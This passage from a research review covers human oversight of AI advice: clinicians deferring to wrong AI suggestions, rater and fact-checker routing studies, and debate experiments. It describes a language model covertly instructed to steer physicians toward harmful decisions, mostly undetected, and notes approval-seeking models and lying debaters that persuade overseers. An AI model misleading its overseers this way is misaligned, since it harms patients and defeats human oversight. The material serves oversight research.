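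However, the comparison group received correct advice on the same cases, so the gap between the groups includes the benefit of that advice. The trial had no unaided group, so it cannot show how many physicians would have reached the right diagnosis alone. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

### Explanations and experience

A 2023 *JAMA* study led by Sarah Jabbour did measure unaided accuracy. Bihorac reports that 457 clinicians in 13 US states evaluated cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline, so the drop measures harm from the advice itself. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to recover the loss. Clinicians who see a highlighted area still have to work out whether it supports the diagnosis.

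Extra detail from an AI can even make clinicians' judgments worse. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, 81 percent of unaided judgments agreed with the reference standard. Agreement fell to 75 percent when the optometrists saw the AI's diagnosis, and to 68 percent when they also saw its segmentation (the structures it had marked in the image). The first drop was not statistically significant without three cases of one eye condition, so the evidence that the diagnosis alone lowers agreement is weak.

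Written explanations had a similar effect on people without medical training in a skin diagnosis study of nearly 800 participants, led by Orson Xu. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

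Experience protected doctors much less in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong.

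The radiologists had just seen the system give ten good suggestions, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The label "AI" is probably not the main cause. *Do as AI say* compared the same kind of advice attributed to an AI and to a human, and physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice from either. Physicians with less expertise in the task were particularly likely to agree with it.

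### Outcomes that contradict the adviser

Doctors in these experiments had to spot errors from the case alone. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, instead showed doctors what happened to each patient, so they could discover that the adviser was wrong.

The experiments used an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, and an invented experimental drug for it. Physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the classification was meaningless. For each patient, the physicians chose whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated ones recovered in both groups. In the second, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients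 recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's classification | Patients treated | Judged effectiveness | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
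| Drug does nothing | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients in the low-sensitivity group. The drug raised each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so withholding it meant nearly seven fewer recoveries in that group. The treatment rates include early patients, whom physicians treated before they had seen enough outcomes to judge the drug. But physicians gave their ratings after seeing all 60 outcomes, and those ratings still followed the AI's classification.

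Following the advice also kept physicians from seeing evidence against it. The average physician in the first experiment left only about three highly sensitive patients untreated, far too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. Both ratings for highly sensitive patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug improved their chances. An overseer trying to learn an adviser's track record has the same problem if it sees outcomes only when it accepts the advice.

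Vinas and colleagues concede that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But these reasons explain the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which should have reflected the recoveries. In the first experiment, the physicians' general attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed the AI's advice.

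### An adviser that tries to mislead

Unlike most planted errors, which are fixed text, a conversational adviser can respond to a doctor's doubts. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested such an adviser with 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care (intensive care for serious brain conditions). Each physician worked through anonymised cases with the same language model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician toward correct options and the other to steer them toward harmful ones.

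On the decisions the researchers targeted, physicians chose the harmful option 2 percent of the time with the helpful version and 49 percent with the misleading one. More experienced physicians did not clearly do better. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the whole study suspected systematic steering.

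This experiment is the closest medical evidence on a strategic adviser, and it weakens the hope that a competent overseer will notice when an adviser starts misleading it. The experiment does not show how likely a model is to mislead without being instructed to. Its misleading version also did not have to hide a rare deception among thousands of honest answers, as a real strategic adviser might.

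### From susceptibility to the effect of real advice

Trials that plant errors in the advice measure how susceptible doctors are to wrong advice. This corresponds to q in the accuracy formula, the share of wrong corrections an overseer accepts, but most of these trials do not record the doctors' first judgments, so q cannot be calculated exactly. The net effect of real advice also depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right.

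The mammogram experiment shows how much the advice's error rate matters. In its last 40 mammograms, 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, and the inexperienced radiologists' results imply an overall accuracy of about 62 percent. If only 5 percent were wrong and the radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, their accuracy would be 77 percent. The very experienced radiologists' accuracy would rise from 71 to 80 percent. But we can't tell whether the advice helped without knowing how accurate the same radiologists were unaided.

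It is also doubtful that doctors behave the same way at different error rates. They may become suspicious and catch more errors when half the cases contain one, but stop looking when only one in 50 does. If so, a trial full of errors understates the harm done by each natural error, even though it overstates how often errors occur.

If explanations add 13 points for laypeople when the AI is right and subtract 21 when it is wrong, as in Xu's study, they help on balance once the AI is right in more than roughly 62 percent of cases. A far more accurate AI could therefore improve laypeople's decisions overall and still mislead them badly whenever it is wrong.

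Planted errors also fall on different cases from natural ones. Researchers can plant an error by replacing a right answer on a case that most doctors would diagnose correctly alone. Natural errors are more likely on difficult cases, where the doctor may well have been wrong without the advice, so the error would cause no bad flip. Planted errors can therefore cause more bad flips per error.

In other ways, planted errors may be too easy to recognise. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians treated simulated intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and received safe or unsafe AI recommendations. The researchers first piloted the cases on other doctors, who agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93 percent of the time. This makes the test fair, because an error that no doctor could recognise can't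 test vigilance, but natural errors don't go through this kind of screening.

To estimate the net effect of a model's advice, researchers have to show doctors the advice unaltered. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had physicians diagnose written cases with conventional resources, then see a customised GPT-4's analysis and revise their answers. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Overall scores, which also covered the reasoning, rose from 75 to 82 percent.

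Other trials have found smaller benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well alone. These results are consistent with the planted-error trials, because advice that is usually right can help slightly on average even if doctors are poor at rejecting it when it is wrong.

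### Judging before seeing the advice

One safeguard against wrong advice is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In Xu's study, both laypeople and physicians deferred more when the AI's recommendation came first, according to Columbia DBMI. Physicians therefore resisted wrong advice partly because they had already thought about the case themselves.

The results look different when the advice has not been made wrong on purpose. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85 percent on average, compared with 82 percent for those who saw it second. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored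 significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

Both results make sense if seeing advice first mainly makes doctors more likely to accept it. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 87 percent alone, so deferring to it more would usually have improved doctors' answers. Deferring more to wrong advice would make their answers worse. Doctors who judge a case before seeing the advice would then be more accurate with a bad adviser and slightly less accurate with a good one, but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

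In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, which Bihorac also describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice did not improve their overall accuracy. So far, there is no good evidence that changing the order alone makes doctors more accurate overall when some of the advice is right and some is wrong.

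Having the doctor judge first also creates a problem if the AI sees the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them, compared with 3 percent when it had not. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answer. Agreement from an AI that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore weaker evidence, as it is from a second pathologist who knows the first diagnosis.

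Bihorac recommends that the doctor and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's. The German safety net already works this way. Even if the practice does not raise accuracy by itself, it leaves a record of whether one changed the other's answer, which a hospital needs to measure good and bad flips. But it takes time, and *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, suggests that AI help may be most useful when it disrupts the doctor's work least.

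### How liability rewards deference

A doctor deciding whether to reject an AI's advice may also consider the risk of a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which mock jurors judged malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient. When the AI had missed it too, about half did, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, which was also more than when the AI had missed it.

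Jurors have some reason to be harsher, since a flag is evidence, and ignoring a warning can be more careless than missing something without one. But a case like this reaches a jury only because the patient was harmed. Jurors don't see the many scans on which the same radiologist correctly dismissed a false alarm, so they have little idea of the downsides of following every flag.

Under the cost rule for accepting corrections, the flag makes a wrong refusal worse for the radiologist. Suppose a missed bleed is ten times as bad for the radiologist personally as an unnecessary follow-up scan. Ordering the scan then makes sense if a bleed is more than 9 percent likely. If a recorded flag makes a missed bleed 46 percent worse for the radiologist, in line with the rise from about 50 to 72.9 percent, the threshold falls to about 6 percent. The radiologist now has reason to order scans for weaker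 suspicions, even though the bleed is no more dangerous to the patient. Bernstein expects some doctors to respond this way, which would raise costs and patients' anxiety.

The pattern extends beyond scans. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 US adults judge physicians who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Legal scholars had argued that following unusual AI advice would increase a doctor's liability. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), the US experimental evidence suggests the opposite, that jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject AI recommendations.

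When clinicians ignore too much good advice, as at Penda, some pressure to accept it could help patients. But fear of a lawsuit makes clinicians more likely to accept any flag, including a wrong one.

Telling jurors how often the AI errs reduces the pressure. Brown University reports that in the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were also more lenient toward a radiologist who had rejected a flag.

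The order of reading also matters legally. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged another missed brain bleed. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75 percent faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 percent for one who read it both before and after. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. A hospital could adopt the double reading for legal protection even if the second reading caught no more bleeds.

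These judgments come from volunteers who read short summaries, and Bettelheim notes that real courts have set few precedents. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would make it even safer legally for doctors to accept all AI advice if it protected those who followed wrong advice but not those who reasonably rejected advice that turned out to be right.

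## Experiments with human raters advised by one model

People paid to rate language models' answers often can't check them against what they already know, as doctors often can with an AI's diagnosis, because many of the questions are on subjects the raters have never studied. Recchia and colleagues tested how such raters handle advice from one model and re-examined an early experiment in which the advice had seemed to work very well.

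### An early success

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first sandwiching experiments in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered four-option questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions for students and professionals, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

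| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result. But only five people worked on each task, and the researchers dropped one from each group because that person had outscored the model without help. The researchers also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for an overseer of a model that knows more than any expert.

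In the transcripts Recchia and colleagues examined, participants answering MMLU questions sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model had the same pattern. People may talk longer about harder questions, but the pattern is no evidence that cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

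By a rough calculation, someone who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57 percent, as these participants did alone. If they instead copy a model that is right on 57 percent of the questions they don't know, they will score 0.43 + (0.57 × 0.57), or about 75 percent, which is what the participants scored with the model's help. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard, and many participants did question it at length. Still, people could gain 18 points this way without catching any of the model's errors.

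The strategy is more accurate than blanket deference only while people know answers that the model doesn't. Once the model knows those answers too, people gain no accuracy by answering the questions themselves.

It can't explain the result on QuALITY, where nobody had read the stories. There, participants found it most reliable to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer. They could then search the story for that passage and judge it themselves.

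### Researching a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues first ran a similar chat experiment with 192 people. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, three of which the model answered correctly. People answered 55 percent of questions correctly on their own and 71 percent after chatting with the model, below the model's 75 percent.

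Each person had one question on which the model's own answer was wrong, and in 72 of those 192 cases (38 percent) they still answered correctly. Together with the overall score, this implies that people sided with the model about 82 percent of the time when it was right and 62 percent when it was wrong. In 40 of the 72 cases, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time.

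The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks:

1. The participant estimated how likely each of the two answers was to be right.
2. The participant read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and revised the estimate. Half of the participants also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.
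3. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. Participants' final answers were 74 percent correct without the research guidance and 73 percent correct with it. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been at least as accurate and would have saved each participant about 16 hours of research.

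The participants showed some discernment, since the odds they gave GPT-4's answer rose about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. But their confidence in wrong answers also rose when they read them, and rose again after they did their research.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes. The participants believed that GPT-4 was probably right. When they researched its answer and found nothing against it, many took this as support. One participant, who had become more confident in a wrong answer about hearsay evidence, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

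Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but only weak evidence if the searcher would probably have missed one. Suppose a rater starts out 75 percent confident in GPT-4's answers, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for one in five wrong answers and for no right ones. The rater's confidence should rise to 79 percent if the search finds no contradiction and fall to zero if it finds one, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 63 percent. Some increases in confidence are reasonable, but an average increase across wrong answers means that people misread what they found or that what they found was misleading.

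The experiment can't fully separate those two explanations, because nobody researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer. The questions that a language model gets wrong may also be the ones on which an ordinary web search misleads a novice. The research guidance probably didn't help either. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39 percent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer. A participant who followed the other suggestions could work hard, find no error and feel reassured that GPT-4 was right.

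### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues avoided asking people to judge every sentence, since people would have been less accurate than their fact-checker. The checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, compared with 75.1 percent for single raters and 80.6 percent for the majority verdict of several raters.

The researchers therefore used confidence-based routing. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If confidence was above 62 percent, the researchers used the checker's verdict. Otherwise, human raters decided without seeing it.

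This sent 280 sentences, about 15 percent, to people. On those, the raters' majority verdict was about 11 percentage points more accurate than the checker's, so overall accuracy rose by about 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent. When the raters also saw web evidence that the checker had collected, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

Both figures may make the results look slightly better than they are. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result. The raters who saw the evidence also came from a pool that included people from earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of their advantage.

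### What to show the rater

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the checker's output help people most. They divided raters into ten groups, one unaided and nine with different displays. The table gives each group's accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, where the checker was right only about 60 percent of the time.

| What raters saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
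|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Reasons or confidence, no verdict (two displays) | better | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict only | better | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse | no clear change |
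| Evidence, reasons and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasons, verdict and confidence | 84% | worse | no clear change |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

"No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group was not statistically significant. The 45 percent is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

Only the display of search results and selected evidence significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the checker was right and did no harm when the checker was wrong. Adding reasons and a verdict helped more when the checker was right, but lowered raters' accuracy by about 16 points when the checker was wrong.

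Showing raters evidence, reasons and the checker's verdict made them agree with the checker more often, but it did not make them any better at telling when the checker was right. Unaided raters, who never saw the verdict, agreed with it on 71 percent of the sentences the checker got right and 39 percent of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. With evidence only, the figures were 79 and 36 percent, a gap of 43 points. With evidence, reasons and a verdict, they were 86 and about 55 percent, a gap of 31 points.

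A verdict with reasons may have this effect because raters who see the checker's reasoning can follow it and agree, which takes less effort than looking for the flaw. Raters who see only quotations have to work out for themselves what the quotations imply about the sentence. The strawberry argument from earlier is persuasive for this reason. Its conclusion follows from the figures it gives, and the omission is easier to notice in the list of quotations than in the argument. In the doubtful cases, the reasoning supported a wrong verdict about 40 percent of the time.

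Other experiments had similar results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed 67.8 percent of right advice and 56.2 percent of wrong advice with a simple display, a gap of about 12 points. With a richer display, people followed 77.4 percent of right advice and 64.6 percent of wrong advice, a gap of about 13 points.

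If Jain and colleagues' raters always responded as they did on these 280 sentences, the full display, which includes the checker's verdict, would be the most accurate option only when the checker was right between about 74 and 76 percent of the time. Below that range, the evidence-only display would do better, and above it, accepting the checker's verdict without any rater would. Jain and colleagues found something similar when they tried matching different displays to different levels of confidence. Some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone on sentences where the checker was more confident, but the checker alone was even more accurate there.

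### Pay, practice and skill

Raters who earn the same whether they are right or wrong have little reason to look for flaws. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent right. Unaided raters offered the bonus were right on 67 percent of the sentences the checker got wrong, compared with 61 percent without it, but overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Raters who saw the evidence, reasons and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the checker was wrong.

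*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. Once they had access to AI advice, they almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong. People who were paid more for right answers sought the advice less, overrode it more often and answered more accurately, but they were still very reluctant to decline. This removes a useful option for an overseer, because a rater who admits to not knowing can pass the case to someone else.

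Practice had a larger effect than money in Jain and colleagues' study. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set. On the doubtful sentences, it rose from 67.3 to 74.1 percent, and showing raters only the evidence no longer helped. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and the checker's confidence, scored 70.0 percent, significantly worse than unaided raters.

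Routing the doubtful cases to human raters still worked. The majority verdict of unaided raters on those cases gave 90.3 percent overall, and giving the raters the evidence raised this to 90.5 percent. The practised raters had presumably learned to find good sources themselves, so the checker's selection no longer helped them much. A display that helps new raters may need replacing within months, and a developer would notice this only by continuing to test an unaided group.

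Skill in the task seems to protect people somewhat from wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with workers from an online platform on judgments about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions led both groups into errors, and the online workers were more susceptible overall. However, the two groups did not differ significantly when they saw only the AI's written reasoning.

### Routing on other tasks

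Confidence-based routing was much less useful in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which covered science questions, long documents, web research, logic puzzles and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 49.9 percent. The best routing rule reached 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

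The gain could have been larger, because people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 percent of all the questions. But the model's confidence didn't indicate which questions those were. On the deception tests, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Jain and colleagues' method depended on a checker whose confidence tracked its accuracy, and developers can't assume this for the cases that matter most for safety.

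The kind of question was sometimes a better guide than confidence to whether to trust the person or the model. In one deception test, people caught chatbots that manipulated someone socially, for example by steering a conversation toward a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as disguised links. A rule that sent social cases to people and technical ones to the model might do better than one based on confidence, but the researchers noticed this pattern afterwards in a small number of cases and did not test such a rule.

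Raters also saw the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on 122 test questions where its confidence was low. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's 37.7. They improved by 17 points on questions the model had got right and by 5 points on those it had got wrong, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance.

In this experiment, people adopted 77 percent of right suggestions and 61 percent of wrong ones. Raters saw the suggestions before answering, so these figures include some who would have given the same answer anyway. The 61 percent counts everyone who adopted either of the two suggestions when the model's preferred answer was wrong. The second suggestion was sometimes right, and 22 percent of those people gave a right answer, so about 48 percent of raters adopted a wrong suggestion on these questions. That is still a lot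 for questions chosen because the model was unsure of them.

### Experts who recognised the answer

The trivia players in Gor and colleagues' study were much better at using advice. Each team had two AI teammates, which gave confidence scores and explanations with their answers. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4 percent of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with the 77.6 percent they would have reached by always picking the better of the two AI answers.

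When a team started out right, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7 percent of the time. When it started out wrong and an AI had the right answer, it failed to adopt that answer 3.9 percent of the time. Both errors were rare, but the experts more often relied on the AIs too little than too much. These rates imply about 1.5 missed corrections and 0.7 switches from a right answer to a wrong one per 100 questions.

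These players had a big advantage over Recchia and colleagues' freelancers. An experienced trivia player who can't recall a name will often recognise it on seeing it, because it fits all the clues, whereas a lay reader of an argument about hearsay won't recognise the right answer in this way. In about half of all cases, the teams had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, so they had little to defend. The organisers had also commissioned questions on which humans and AI would have different weaknesses, so each side had plenty of the other's errors to correct.

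When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team kept its wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it may be, but a two-to-one majority is also a sensible reason to keep an answer. That majority is less reliable, though, if the AI that agrees makes the same mistakes as people.

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the AI teammates' explanations. The best single predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76 percent accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72 percent), as judged by a language model. More superficial features predicted which explanation the teams would trust, including the presence of quotations (70 percent) and similarity to the question's wording (66 percent). A model trained to win approval could easily learn to add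 quotations and repeat the question's words.

Only one feature, whether the explanation tied its answer to specific evidence in the question, was among the best predictors of both correctness and trust. In one game, two AI teammates disagreed, and the less confident one cited the clues more closely. The players trusted its citation, switched to its answer and were right. Teams were 12 percent more likely to abandon wrong answers when explanations cited specific clues. But nobody assigned the explanations at random, so the AI systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways.

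### The average over many experiments

Experiments in which people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone are exceptions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination did better than the stronger party alone when that party was the human, but worse when it was the AI.

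Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), which means the average assisted person did better than about 70 percent of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

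This average helps explain why Jain and colleagues succeeded. Their raters were weaker than the checker overall, and even with its help they couldn't match it across the full set of sentences. Routing selected the sentences on which the raters were stronger, which is where human-model combinations tend to gain.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. This is compatible with the harm from verdicts given with reasons, because explanations that lead people to accept more advice usually help when the AI is the stronger party.

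Dividing the work between people and a model was also associated with better results, compared with both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. But a bad division can be worse than none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, people answered the parts where its confidence was low, and the model assembled the final answer. This method helped with web research, where the parts were separate facts to look up, but it gave the wrong answer on all 17 low-confidence deception cases. The model had split those conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously.

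### Answering first

Experiments outside medicine have also tested whether it helps to answer before seeing the advice. Jain and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which measures of this kind reduced over-reliance. Bowman and colleagues cite another, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. Some of Bowman and colleagues' own participants asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for its answer, and one said this helped them avoid being "primed into believing false answers".

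People can over-rely on advice less without getting better at telling good advice from bad, though. The order may mostly affect how readily they accept advice, as in Everett and colleagues' trial with doctors.

Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in GPT-4's errors even though they had all recorded an estimate before seeing its answer. In those first estimates, the average probability on the right answer was about 53 percent, little better than a coin flip. Someone who has only guessed has no reason to hold on to the guess when a fluent argument contradicts it. Gor and colleagues' players, who had years of practice, also answered first, and they almost never gave up a right answer. Their tournament had no group that saw the AI answers first, so we can't tell how much of their success came from answering first and how much from what they knew.

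## Experiments in which two advisers argue before a judge

An overseer with a single adviser hears only one side of the case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in earlier consultancy experiments with people, many of the overseers' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate adds a second adviser, who argues for the opposite answer and wins only if the overseer, usually called the judge, picks it.

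In the strawberry case, a second adviser would have good reason to point out that the first had quoted only the bottom of a range. The rater would no longer have to discover the omission, only decide which objection still holds after the reply. Here, they could do that by reading the quoted source.

### The assumption behind debate

The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Elasky and Nakasako explain that if they are, the truth should win in the long run, and even short debates should be informative. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere, and an opponent needs to find only one such conflict, while the liar must answer every challenge.

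*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that a lying debater can win by being more convincing than the truthful one. Once both arguments are beyond the judge's reasoning, the judge may have no reliable way to tell which debater is truthful. The paper proposes that the models resolve their disagreement themselves and the judge verify the answer they agree on. The judge then doesn't have to choose between competing arguments, but two models that share an error would have no disagreement to resolve.

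There is some evidence for the assumption. Kenton and colleagues tested several models in 2024, and every one was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. One would want this advantage to grow with debating skill, so that debate keeps working as models improve, but it was not clearly larger for more skilled debaters. The models' developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers than a model trained only to win.

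### Early results

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and tested it on image classification. Later experiments used reading comprehension, with people as both debaters and judges, and the same long stories that Bowman and colleagues used. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* found no significant benefit, and neither did an experiment with one-turn debate. Jain and colleagues' raters also gained nothing from reading two opposing fact-checks with no replies. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates between skilled people helped judges who could not see the story, but that debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan and colleagues then got good results with language models in the same kind of task.

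Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps when the judge lacks ability, not just access to a text. They used nine sets of two-option questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The researchers also had the judges answer without any adviser, which was a harder standard for debate to beat. When the advisers could read an article that the judge could not, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than alone, although giving the judge the article worked best. When the advisers and the judge had the same information, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and it made the strongest judge do worse on text questions.

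### People who change their minds after a debate

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models. Their questions covered ten topics, such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). Each participant first said which of two general claims about a topic was true, then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. They then read three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Another group questioned a single consultant, which the researchers assigned to argue for the right answer half the time.

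Because everyone gave a first judgment, the good and bad flips can be counted:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Good flips among those who started wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Bad flips among those who started right | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

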